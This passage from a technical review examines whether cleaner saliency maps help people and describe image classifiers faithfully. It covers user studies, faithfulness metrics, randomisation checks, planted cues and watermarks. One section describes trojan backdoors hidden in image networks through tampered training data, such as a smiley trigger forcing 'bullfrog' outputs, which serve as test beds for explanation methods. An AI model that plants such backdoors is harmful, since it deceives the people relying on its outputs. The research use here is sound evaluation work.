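Müller's review covers 68 user studies, 47 of which compared showing people saliency maps with showing them no explanation. Of these 47, 26 found some benefit, 33 found no effect in at least some respect, and 14 found some harm, with some studies counted more than once because they reported several outcomes. The counts don't distinguish large effects from small ones, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

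The results depended most on what people had to do. Maps most consistently helped people find out that a network relied on the wrong thing, such as an accidental cue in the training photographs. They rarely helped people classify images, whether the task was easy or hard. The main exception was that people who saw maps while learning to distinguish similar categories did better in a later test without maps.

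In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested how well people classified images with a network's help. Saliency maps helped them no more than similar pictures from the training set did. On a harder task with dog breeds, people who saw the maps did worse than the network did alone. Automatic scores again correlated poorly with how well people and the network performed together.

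Trust seems to be part of the explanation. Several studies in Müller's review found that maps made people agree with a network more often without making them more accurate. In one, people became more likely to accept the network's low-confidence answers and less likely to accept its high-confidence ones. In another, maps led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images. When a map highlights something relevant, people tend to infer that the network must be right, but a network can use the correct part of an image and still misclassify it.

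### Whether tidiness itself helped

Few of the studies varied only the look of a map. When researchers compared good and bad maps, they usually meant maps that highlight relevant or irrelevant areas, which is closer to plausibility than to tidiness. Even this difference mattered surprisingly little. For example, people who estimated the ages of faces were no more accurate with normal maps than with distorted ones. However, one study found that maps helped only when people had rated them highly, and that poorly rated maps made performance worse.

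Well-placed, easily understood maps can also do harm. In one experiment, they led people to agree with the network whether it was right or wrong. In another, people seemed to copy the network's mistakes more readily when the map was easier to use. Jacovi and Goldberg had this danger in mind, but a faithful map can also cause it if users treat a record of which parts of the image the network used as a sign that its answer is correct.

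In the review's best comparison of visual styles, radiologists looking for bone fractures were more accurate with detailed maps than with coarse ones, but only the more experienced radiologists benefited. Smoothing away fine detail could therefore remove something experts need. Another study found no difference between marking the important areas with colour and blurring the rest of the picture.

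Adding information about what the network detected in a highlighted area had a more consistent effect. Researchers showed similar pictures from the training set, for example, or named concepts such as stripes and showed how strongly the network responded to them. In every study in Müller's review that combined such information with a saliency map, the combination helped people more than the map alone. With only the map, someone who sees a bright patch on a fox's head, however clean its outline, has to guess whether the network responded to the ears, the colour of the fur or a texture too fine to see.

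## Whether cleaner maps describe the network more accurately

Researchers disagree about whether odd-looking pixels affect the network's answer on normal photographs, whether removing them from a map also removes information, and which standard to judge by. Experiments can test fairly directly whether cleaning removes information, by scoring a map before and after.

### When smoothing helps and when it harms

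Smoothing a finished map can't add information about the network, because it uses only the original map. But it can improve the ranking of the pixels, much as averaging several poor measurements gives a better one.

Suppose the first four pixels in a row of eight each contribute 2 to the class score and the last four each contribute 1. A saliency method makes errors that alternate between +2 and −2, so its map is 4, 0, 4, 0, 3, −1, 3, −1. This map ranks the fifth pixel above the second, even though the second contributes more. Averaging the map over each group of four pixels gives 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which are the true contributions.

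Now suppose the network skips every other position, and the pixels actually contribute 4, 0, 4, 0, 3, −1, 3, −1. The same map is now correct, and averaging makes it less accurate. Both cases produce the same map, so the only way to find out whether smoothing helps is to test it on the network.

### A filter chosen by its score

Muzellec and colleagues remove fine detail from gradients with a filter called FORGrad, which takes out all waves finer than some cut-off before the saliency method uses the gradient. They chose the cut-off by trying a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and keeping the one with the highest faithfulness, which they define as the insertion score minus the deletion score. They did this separately for every combination of network and method, and the best value varied. For gradient × input on a ResNet50 it was 10, on a scale where 224 means no filtering, so the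 filter kept only broad patches.

They then measured faithfulness on 1,280 other photographs:

| Method (ResNet50) | Original | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The filtered SmoothGrad maps scored almost as high as those of RISE, which scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 photographs, compared with 48 seconds for SmoothGrad. Filtering was less effective on other networks. It raised the gradient map's score from 0.09 to 0.10 on a vision transformer, and lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.11 to 0.07 on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

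The photographs were new, so the higher scores did not come from fitting the filter to particular pictures. But the same measure had been used to select the filter. FORGrad made almost no difference on another measure, μFidelity, which is based on hiding random sets of pixels and is high when the network's score falls most for the pixels the map rates highly. The gradient map scored 0.40 before filtering and 0.39 after. Muzellec and colleagues attributed this to a bias in μFidelity towards scattered maps, and they had some evidence for it, since meaningless scattered maps scored 0.31 and meaningless blobs only 0.14.

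The improvement in faithfulness also came almost entirely from insertion. When Muzellec and colleagues repeated the test with random noise as the infill, filtering raised the gradient map's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened its deletion score, from 0.08 to 0.09. Insertion improved for six of the seven methods in the table, and deletion for only one. If the fine detail were only error, one might expect filtering to improve deletion too.

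### Scattered pixels and solid patches

Deletion may not compare a speckled map and a smooth one fairly. Removing a solid patch might do more damage than removing the same number of scattered pixels, since a patch can hide a whole object. If so, a smooth map could get a better deletion score even if the network had used the specks.

Muzellec and colleagues measured the effect of shape using maps that had nothing to do with the network. They placed a soft blob at a random position, and then made a second map by scattering the blob's pixels over the whole image. The averages for 1,000 maps of each kind show the opposite of what one might expect:

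| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.316 | 0.127 |
| Random blob | 0.187 | 0.205 |
| Same blob, scattered | 0.179 | 0.138 |

Removing meaningless scattered dots did more damage than removing a random patch, and their deletion score was 0.067 better. This is plausible, because holes all over a photograph disturb every part of it, while a random patch often leaves most of the object visible. The gradient map's deletion score was only 0.011 better than the dots'. A speckled map therefore gets most of its good deletion score from being speckled.

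This helps explain why filtering didn't improve deletion scores, since smooth maps start at a disadvantage. It also means that a good deletion score is poor evidence that the network used the specks. Even if a smoothed map scored better despite this disadvantage, that wouldn't prove the specks were unused. The score depends on the order of all the pixels, so a smoothed map could score better by ranking the rest of the object more accurately, even if it lost some specks that mattered.

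The insertion result is more convincing. The two meaningless maps had nearly the same insertion score, so smoothness alone can't explain the improvement from 0.27 to 0.37. Smoothness combined with rough information about the object's location still could, since Gupta and colleagues' blob in the centre of the image did well on insertion. In that case, the filter would have turned the gradient's rough location information into a shape the network recognises more easily, without making the map more accurate about individual pixels.

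### Retraining after removing the pixels

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The test replaces the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest in both the training and test images, then trains a new network on the altered images. If the map is good, the new network should be less accurate.

On several large collections of photographs, many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random. Only VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad did better, and Hooker and colleagues noted that some other ways of combining noisy copies were no better than the underlying method, despite requiring far more computation. In Kim and colleagues' retraining test, the plain gradient map also did no better than chance.

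The two successful methods use the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad but combine them differently. Squared SmoothGrad squares each copy's derivative $g_k$ before averaging, so opposite signs no longer cancel. The average of the squares is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k^2=\bar{g}^{\,2}+\mathrm{Var}(g)$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the SmoothGrad value and $\mathrm{Var}(g)$ measures how much the derivative fluctuates between copies. VarGrad keeps only the second term. Two pixels and four noisy copies are enough to see the difference:

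| Derivatives in the four copies | SmoothGrad | Squared SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, −4, 4, −4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The methods that beat random removal keep the fluctuation that SmoothGrad was designed to cancel, and VarGrad measures only that fluctuation. This is hard to explain if the fluctuation is pure noise. One possible explanation is that the sign of a derivative may be arbitrary, while its typical size still marks places where the network responds strongly. This fits the results of Muzellec and colleagues, in which Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad had the best unfiltered scores of the seven methods and filtering did not improve their scores.

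The ranking isn't secure, though, because Rong and colleagues' less visible infill put SmoothGrad ahead of both methods.

A map can also fail ROAR and still describe the original network accurately. Suppose the evidence for a class appears in two places and the network uses only one of them. A correct map highlights that place. Removing it would make the original network fail, but a network retrained without it could learn to use the other place and lose no accuracy.

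### Estimating the damage done by blurring

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, kept the original network and tried to estimate how much harm the hiding itself does. They blurred more and more of each ImageNet photograph, starting with the pixels a map ranks highest, and recorded the accuracy of a ResNet50. Their fidelity score $F$ is the total loss of accuracy up to some fraction of the image, measured as an area. They assumed that it has two parts,

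$$F=F_I+F_A$$

where $F_I$ comes from the loss of information and $F_A$ from the unnatural look of the blurred image. Only $F$ can be measured directly. The corresponding loss when one blurs the lowest-ranked pixels first is $U=U_I+U_A$.

To separate the parts, Brocki and Chung repeated the test with the wrong maps. They took each mask from another, randomly chosen photograph and shifted it by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction, so that it would not simply land on an object in the centre. Such a mask has the usual texture but no connection to what matters in the photograph. The information lost should then be about the same whether one blurs its highest-ranked or its lowest-ranked pixels first, so it cancels when one subtracts the two losses:

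$$F^s-U^s\approx F_A-U_A$$

The letter $s$ marks the results with the borrowed masks. Since $U_A$ can't be larger than $U$, the damage from blurring is at most

$$F_A\le\delta=U+F^s-U^s$$

and the part due to lost information lies between $F-\delta$ and $F$. These are the results after blurring up to 20 per cent of the pixels, all multiplied by 100:

| Method | Fidelity $F$ | Possible damage $\delta$ | Range for lost information |
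|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 3.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 to 3.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 to 6.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 5.5 to 5.7 |
| Random | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 to 2.1 |

Dividing these areas by the 20 per cent of pixels gives the average loss of accuracy. Blurring lowered the network's accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points with the gradient map, 30 with SmoothGrad and about 10 with random pixels. On this test, the cleaner map picks out pixels that affect the network's accuracy more.

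The methods ranked in much the same order when Brocki and Chung blurred up to 40 per cent of the pixels. SmoothGrad scored 17.3 and squared SmoothGrad 16.8, each with possible damage of 1.0, so their ranges overlap. The gradient map scored 12.6 and random pixels 8.1.

The estimated damage was largest for random pixels, which agrees with Muzellec and colleagues' finding that scattered holes are especially disruptive. But the estimate relies on a borrowed mask doing as much damage as the image's own mask. Brocki and Chung defended this assumption by saying that blurring, unlike making an adversarial example, doesn't involve searching for changes that fool the network on a particular image. That is only partly reassuring for a gradient map, because the map marks the pixels to which the network is most sensitive in that particular photograph. Blurring them could disturb the network more than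 blurring the same pattern in another photograph, and borrowed masks wouldn't reveal the difference.

*Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding altered images to the network's training data to avoid the problem. This makes the test images more like the training images, but, as with ROAR, the resulting network is different from the original.

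### Replacing the layers that make the grid

Herdt and colleagues tried to remove the cause of the checkerboard from a trained network. They replaced every convolution that moves two positions at a time, except the first. Each replacement is a convolution that visits every position, a step that shrinks the array by blending neighbouring values, and another convolution. They trained the replacements to reproduce the original layers' output and left the rest of the network unchanged.

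This surrogate behaves almost exactly like the original. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 had an accuracy of 76.15 per cent and its surrogate 76.05. Herdt and colleagues also tried two simpler changes that need no training. One averages the derivatives over four slightly shifted positions in the backward pass, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The other averages the layer's outputs over four shifted inputs, which changes the predictions and lowered the accuracy of a ResNet34 from 73.29 to 53.25 per cent.

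The maps in the hidden layers come from DeepLift, a method that explains the difference between an image's score and that of a reference image. The table compares the maps with those from the original network, using total variation as the measure of noise.

| Change | Reduction in noise | Change in insertion score | Change in deletion score (an increase is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate layers | 10.5% | +2.14% | +11.8% |
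| Averaged derivatives | 13.9% | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Averaged outputs | 17.2% | −7.02% | +44.2% |

The smoother the maps were, the worse they scored on both insertion and deletion. Herdt and colleagues call the surrogate's scores comparable to the original's, which is fair for insertion but too favorable for deletion. The surrogate's deletion score may be worse partly because that test puts smooth maps at a disadvantage.

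They suggest that the skipping layers make some pixels count more than others, so the original network may rely on fewer pixels, while the surrogate uses them more evenly. If so, the grid accurately showed how the original network treats its input, as in the second version of the eight-pixel example. The surrogate's cleaner map would then be evidence only about the surrogate.

### Faithfulness scores in 2026

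More recent scores suggest that the value of smoothness depends on the network. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) compared nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, again using insertion minus deletion. The table shows five of them. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Ra-NEM is the paper's new method.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
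|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.296 | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.325 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.313 | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.502 | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.254 |
| RISE | 0.532 | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.395 | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.506 |

RISE and Grad-CAM++, which make smooth maps, score much higher than integrated gradients, which makes grainy ones, on the two older networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. But integrated gradients scores higher than both on the vision transformer. Møller and colleagues suggest that a preference for connected areas suits some convolutional networks but may be a disadvantage for networks that divide the image into patches. They add that the integrated gradients maps for the transformer are of limited use to people, despite their high score.

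FORGrad improved scores less here than in Muzellec and colleagues' experiments. It raised the gradient map's score from 0.294 to 0.308 and that of integrated gradients from 0.374 to 0.407. The paper reports these figures for ResNet50, but the unfiltered scores are identical to its averages over all four networks, so it's unclear which networks the figures describe.

Ra-NEM trains a second network to rank the pixels while the original network stays fixed. At each training step it picks several random numbers $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, replaces the others, and adjusts the ranking so that the original network still gives its answer a high probability. Averaged over all values of $k$, that probability is the insertion score, so Ra-NEM is trained directly on the score used to test it. Its maps are sharper than those of RISE. In a photograph of a hammer, Ra-NEM marks the shaft and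 the outline of the head. Møller and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't need most of the head, though it may still use the unmarked part when it is visible.

The size of the scores also depends on what replaces the pixels. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blur, although it stayed ahead of RISE and integrated gradients both times. Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Muzellec and colleagues reported 0.18 for the gradient map on a ResNet50, less than half of what Møller and colleagues report for another version of the same network.

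Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues had already warned about this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They found that researchers calculated such scores inconsistently and that the differences had a significant effect. They also applied methods psychologists use to test the reliability of questionnaires, and found that the scores could be unreliable for individual maps. FORGrad's effect on the gradient map here, a difference of 0.014, is small compared with the effect of changing the infill.

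Some researchers also report how little a map changes after they add faint noise to the photograph. Smooth maps tend to do well on this test, but that isn't evidence that they are accurate. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) showed that a map gets the best possible score if it is the same for every image, and such a map explains nothing.

### Tidy maps from random networks

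In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, a few layers at a time, and makes the map again after each step, without hiding any pixels. If the map stays the same, it doesn't show what the network learned. Herdt and colleagues report that some methods gave similar maps for trained and random networks, which means the maps depended on the architecture and not on the training.

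A tidy map can describe the network inaccurately. A method that traced the edges in every photograph would produce neat, recognisable maps of dogs and cars, but it would produce the same maps for a network that can't tell a dog from a car. Kim and colleagues criticised Guided Backpropagation on similar grounds, yet the method scored 0.31 in Muzellec and colleagues' test, well above the plain gradient map's 0.18.

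Muzellec and colleagues ran the randomisation test on their cleaned maps and found that filtering didn't change which methods passed.

Passing the test doesn't mean much, however, because a map of random noise would change completely every time and also pass. Møller and colleagues measured the rank correlation between maps from the trained and randomised networks, which is 0 if they are unrelated. Integrated gradients averaged 0.016 and the gradient map 0.075, so both passed.

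A map can also fail the test without being wrong. For example, a picture might show a white digit on a black background, where black has the value 0 and covers 80 per cent of the picture. Gradient × input is 0 on every black pixel, whether the network is trained or random. The two networks' maps would agree on at least 80 per cent of the picture, and both could be correct. A random network also still responds to its input, so strong edges can affect its output, and a faithful map of the random network might look rather like a faithful map of the trained one.

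The result may also depend on how one compares the maps. For Grad-CAM++, Møller and colleagues found average correlations of 0.240 on ResNet50 and −0.485 on VGG16. Those nearly cancel in an average over networks, but the maps on VGG16 are still related, because a correlation of −0.485 means the random network's map tended to reverse the trained network's order.

Herdt and colleagues combined randomisation with insertion and deletion. As they randomised more layers of a ResNet34, the scores became considerably worse, which suggests that the maps depend on what the network learned. But even with every layer randomised, the deletion score was slightly better than for a map of random noise, so a small part of a good deletion score can come from the architecture alone.

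### Why adversarially trained networks have cleaner gradients

Adversarial training uses images altered slightly to make the network fail. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the cleaner gradient maps of networks trained this way partly to the direction of their gradients. A linear classifier also shows how the specks can disappear.

Let the label $y$ be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let pixel $i$ be brighter than average by $\mu_i$ in cat photographs and darker by the same amount in dog photographs. The classifier has weights $w_i$, and its answer is right when $y\,(w\cdot x)$ is positive, with pixel values measured from the average. An opponent who may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ does the most harm by moving each one against its weight, so the average after the worst change is

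$$\sum_i w_i\mu_i-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

A weight on pixel $i$ can add at most $|w_i|(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon)$ to this total. If the pixel's shift is smaller than $\varepsilon$, any weight on it does harm. When all pixels vary at random by the same amount, the best weights are proportional to

$$\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\,0)$$

while ordinary training, where $\varepsilon=0$, gives weights proportional to $\mu_i$.

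In an invented example, a picture has 224 by 224 pixels. A hundred pixels on the animal's face have a shift of 0.005, and 9,900 scattered over the rest of the picture have a shift of 0.001. The remaining pixels carry no information. Each pixel also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the opponent may change pixels by up to 0.002.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
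|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the scattered pixels in the map, relative to the face | 0.2 | 0 |
| Accuracy on normal images | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy after the worst permitted change | 6.6% | 72.6% |

The ordinary classifier's gradient map shows a bright face surrounded by fainter specks, while the adversarially trained classifier's map shows only the face. Both maps are correct because each displays its classifier's weights exactly. The second map is cleaner because the adversarially trained classifier no longer uses the scattered pixels, which also makes it less accurate on normal images.

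Using the cleaner map to explain the ordinary classifier would be a mistake, because it would leave out the scattered pixels, which supply about 80 per cent of that classifier's average score. Filtering those pixels out of the ordinary classifier's own map would remove the same evidence.

Adversarial training also reduces accuracy in real networks. The adversarially trained ResNet50 that Herdt and colleagues used classified 57.89 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.15 per cent for the ordinary one. The best maps for the ordinary ResNet50 came from hidden layers, but the adversarially trained one got its best insertion score from a map made at the pixels. This suggests that its pixel gradients are more informative about its answers.

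Adversarial training doesn't change the layout of the layers, so it shouldn't remove the grid. In Herdt and colleagues' experiments, surrogate layers still reduced gradient noise by 14.1 per cent in the adversarially trained network, compared with 8.2 per cent in the ordinary ResNet50. The reduction may have been larger because the training had already removed other kinds of noise, so the grid made up more of what was left.

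## Cases in which the cause of the artifact is known

In insertion, deletion and retraining tests, researchers infer what a network used from how it, or a replacement, performs on altered photographs. They can test a map more directly by controlling the network or its training data, so that they know in advance which pixels the map should highlight. For example, they can plant a cue that the network has to use, or cut the connection between some pixels and the output. Sometimes they can also trace an artifact to the part of the network that produces it.

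### Bird photographs with random labels

A network may ignore a planted cue and use the rest of the picture. To prevent this, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, took photographs of two easily confused bird species and gave each photograph one of two labels at random, so the birds carried no information about the label. They then altered part of every photograph that had the first label, by blurring it, changing its brightness, shifting its hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A network with high accuracy therefore had to be using the alteration.

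Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way, and 70 of them exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For those networks, they measured how much of each map's total score fell in the region $F$ that the alteration could affect:

$$\text{share}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. They expected a share close to 100 per cent, whatever the size of the region. They tested five methods, including the gradient map, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, and none came close consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent in regions that covered an average of 40 per cent of the image. Per pixel, it gave these regions about 3.3 times as much score as the rest of the image. This is much better than chance, but almost a third of the score still fell outside the region.

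Requiring the full 100 per cent may be too strict for some of these alterations. To detect that part of a photograph has been brightened, a network may have to compare it with its surroundings. Let $w$ be the general brightness of the photograph and $s$ the added brightness. A pixel inside the region has the value $a=s+w$, and one outside has the value $b=w$. The network can recover the cue exactly by computing $a-b=s$. The outside pixel carries no information about the label by itself, but its weight is −1, so a gradient map would correctly show both pixels as equally bright. Statisticians call an input like $b$ a suppressor, because it cancels unwanted variation in another input. This objection is weaker for a watermark, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the picture.

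Zhou and colleagues also considered unaltered photographs. If a watermark always means the first label, an empty corner is evidence for the second, and a map that highlights the empty corner is correct. In practice, the methods often identified the corner better when it contained a watermark than when it was empty. One likely reason is that the network detects the watermark and defaults to the second label when there isn't one. Another is that methods such as LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't easily create one.

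In a further experiment, each photograph kept its original label with probability $r$, so the birds became useful again as $r$ rose above 0.5. Under one game-theoretic way of dividing the credit, the altered region should get at least $1.5-r$ of the total for a perfect classifier, which is 70 per cent when $r=0.8$. As $r$ rose, SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as expected, but the gradient map's did so only in photographs that had the watermark. For the other alterations, even SHAP, which approximates this division of credit, didn't follow the pattern. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before relying on it, by training a network that is guaranteed to use a known cue and checking that the method finds that cue.

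### Triggers that take over the answer

A trojan, or backdoor, is a rule that someone hides in a network by tampering with a small part of its training data. When a trigger appears in the input, the network produces an output chosen in advance. Trojans are a useful test for saliency maps because the experimenter knows what caused the wrong output.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, hid 12 trojans in an ImageNet network. Four of them were triggered by a small picture pasted over about 8 per cent of the image. A smiley face, for example, made the network classify 95.8 per cent of test images as bullfrogs. Casper and colleagues made saliency maps of such images with 16 standard methods and measured how well each map correlated with the area of the trigger. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple filter that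 outlines everything in a photograph without using the network.

This is a poor result, especially since the methods were given images that contained the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown trojan might not have. But the area of the trigger only approximates what a correct map would highlight. The network may recognise a smiley face by its eyes and mouth, so a correct map might leave most of the face dark. Two of the four pasted triggers also worked only on one class. A green star turned a wallet into an "orangutan" but was meant to have no effect on other objects, so the network had to recognise the wallet as well as the star. Highlighting the wallet would be correct but would lower the map's score.

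Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used the network's answers as well as the trigger's area. They kept two versions of every photograph, a clean one $x$ and one with the trigger, $\tilde{x}$. A map of the second version picks out some percentage of the pixels, marked by 1 in the mask $S$, and the test restores those pixels from the clean version:

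$$\hat{x}=\tilde{x}\odot(1-S)+x\odot S$$

If the map has found the trigger, replacing a few pixels should make the false answer disappear. The replacement pixels come from the same photograph and fit their surroundings, which largely avoids the usual problem with infill.

Yang and colleagues found that, for a half-transparent watermark, grainy maps from gradients and integrated gradients were generally more accurate than the smooth maps of Grad-CAM and a related method. SmoothGrad was among the best at locating the important pixels. Ignoring the sign of each derivative also consistently improved the gradient-based methods. This fits the earlier success of squared SmoothGrad, which also discards the sign.

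Yang and colleagues also tried invisible triggers that differ from image to image, and the grainy methods removed the false answer very effectively. But a method can do well on this test by damaging a fragile pattern without locating it precisely. On large ImageNet photographs, restoring random pixels was enough to break these triggers, so they left ImageNet out of this test. Even the Grad-CAM maps, which are too coarse to follow individual pixels, gave competitive results on the smaller images.

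Yang and colleagues found that making a trigger more visible did not make it easier for these methods to locate. They suggest that a network learns an obvious trigger so easily that its weights need little adjustment. Zhou and colleagues had found much the same with their planted cues, where only SHAP's maps of watermarks improved consistently as the cue became more visible.

### Watermarks that carry no information

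All the networks in these trojan tests responded to the trigger, so a map could have highlighted the trigger because the network used it or because it stood out from the photograph. *Feature salience* separates these explanations by comparing networks for which the same watermark was useful to different degrees.

The study trained small convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half the photographs of each animal and predicted nothing. In the third, it never appeared during training.

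Tests on new photographs confirmed that the first group of networks had learned the watermark as a cue. Their AUC was 0.92 when the watermark still predicted the animal and 0.79 when it was equally common in photographs of both animals. The second group's AUC was about 0.89 in both cases. If saliency maps show the evidence a network has learned for each class, the watermark should be much brighter in the first group's maps than in the second's.

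It was only slightly brighter. The study divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. In all three groups, this ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains. Deconvolution is an older method that sends signals backwards through the network. The last two rows are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

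| Method | Watermark present or absent | Watermark informative or uninformative in training | All three training settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 15% |

The figures in the last column are higher because networks trained without watermarked images gave the watermark the most importance. The study concludes that the maps mainly follow visually prominent structure in the photograph, much as an edge detector does. This challenges the usual lesson drawn from the source tag in the horse photographs, since LRP might have highlighted the tag even if the tag had no predictive value. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues had confirmed the tag's role by editing the photographs.

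An uninformative watermark can still affect a network's output. In the second group, it may have acted as a suppressor. Where it covered part of an animal, the network could have used the rest of the watermark to work out what lay underneath. The networks in the third group had no chance to learn to ignore the watermark. Their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 when half the photographs had the watermark, so it evidently changed some of their outputs. In both groups, a highlight on the watermark could correctly show that the network was sensitive to it. The highlight would mislead only someone who took it as a sign that the network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs, but people use these maps to find that kind of mistake.

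A second experiment is harder to explain in this way. The study reversed the image encoding, so that 0 meant the brightest value and 1 the darkest, and trained new networks. The photographs contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. Yet with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to its area instead of raising it. Integrated gradients did the same in two of the three settings, while Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance.

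The arithmetic of some methods accounts for much of this reversal. Integrated gradients multiplies an average derivative by the pixel's distance from a baseline, usually 0. A watermark that lightens a pixel from 0.5 to 0.7 increases that distance by 40 per cent. With the reversed encoding, the same watermark changes the pixel from 0.5 to 0.3 and reduces the distance by 40 per cent. The network may respond to the pixel in the same way in both cases.

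*Feature salience* varied what the network had learned about the watermark without changing the watermark's appearance. Yang and colleagues, who found no benefit from a more visible trigger, varied the trigger's visibility while the network's dependence on it stayed high. The results seem to conflict, but both could hold if the methods respond more to the presence of a foreign pattern than to its strength or meaning.

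The 2026 study used one type of network with 128-by-128 images, left each method at its default settings, and didn't test the plain gradient map or Grad-CAM. A similar experiment on the lightness of whole photographs gave much the same result for every method except Deconvolution. The study's evidence against the tested methods is strong for this kind of task, but extending it to every network or every mapping method would be premature.

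### A highlight on an empty corner

A small textbook demonstration shows how easily one could mistake a correct highlight for an artifact. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a book he produced largely with an AI model, Birchfield (2026) trains one network to tell cats from automobiles, and a second on the same photographs with a white 5-by-5 square added to the top left corner of every automobile photograph. The table shows each network's accuracy and how often the brightest point of its saliency map fell inside that corner square.

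| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Gradient map peaks in corner | Grad-CAM peaks in corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The last row is the surprising one, because the clean photographs have no marker. A person looking at the map would see a bright patch over ordinary sky or carpet and might well dismiss it. But the corner covers only 2.4 per cent of the image, so chance placement would rarely put the peak there. Birchfield's explanation is that the network relies on that corner even when the marker is missing.

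The accuracy figures support him. The marker raises the second network's accuracy from 63 to 98 per cent, so the contents of that corner clearly affect the answer. Because every automobile in training had a marker, an empty corner is good evidence for "cat". Zhou and colleagues described this situation, in which a map should highlight the place where a cue would have been. Their methods often failed to highlight it, but Grad-CAM did so here in most cases.

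The demonstration uses only one small network for each condition, 300 training photographs per class, and one marker in one place. Birchfield doesn't report how often the first network's maps peak in the corner of clean photographs, which would have been the natural comparison. One network also isn't enough to establish his conclusion that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy of the two methods when the marker is absent.

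The first network's maps never peaked on the marker, even though it was bright and sharp-edged. In *Feature salience*, by contrast, networks with no experience of a watermark highlighted it most. The measures differ, since an area can receive twice the average score without containing the highest point. The methods also differ, and neither of Birchfield's multiplies the result by the pixel's brightness.

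### How a network can recognise the edge of a picture

Padding probably explains how Birchfield's second network could single out an empty corner. A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, and this network then pools its responses over the whole image. Without padding, a blank patch in the corner should therefore produce much the same response as one in the middle.

Most convolutional networks surround an array with zeros before sliding the grid of weights over it, so that the output is as large as the input. Near the edge, some of the weights then fall on zeros instead of on the picture. Take a plain image whose pixels all equal 1 and a three-by-three grid with 8 in the centre and −1 in the other eight positions. This grid responds to contrast:

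| Position | Weights that fall on the image | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | 8 and eight times −1 | 0 |
| Edge | 8 and five times −1 | 3 |
| Corner | 8 and three times −1 | 5 |

The image is uniform, but the layer produces a bright frame with even brighter corners. Later layers can combine such responses and, if the weights are uneven, distinguish the top left corner from the others. A network could then learn that an empty top left corner means "cat".

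Padding can also create an artifact directly in a gradient map. With a 3×3 filter whose weights all equal 1, an interior pixel contributes to nine outputs, an edge pixel to six and a corner pixel to four. The derivatives of the summed output are therefore 9, 6 and 4, so the map of a blank image has a dark frame. Like the grids that pooling produces, this frame depends on the layout of the layers.

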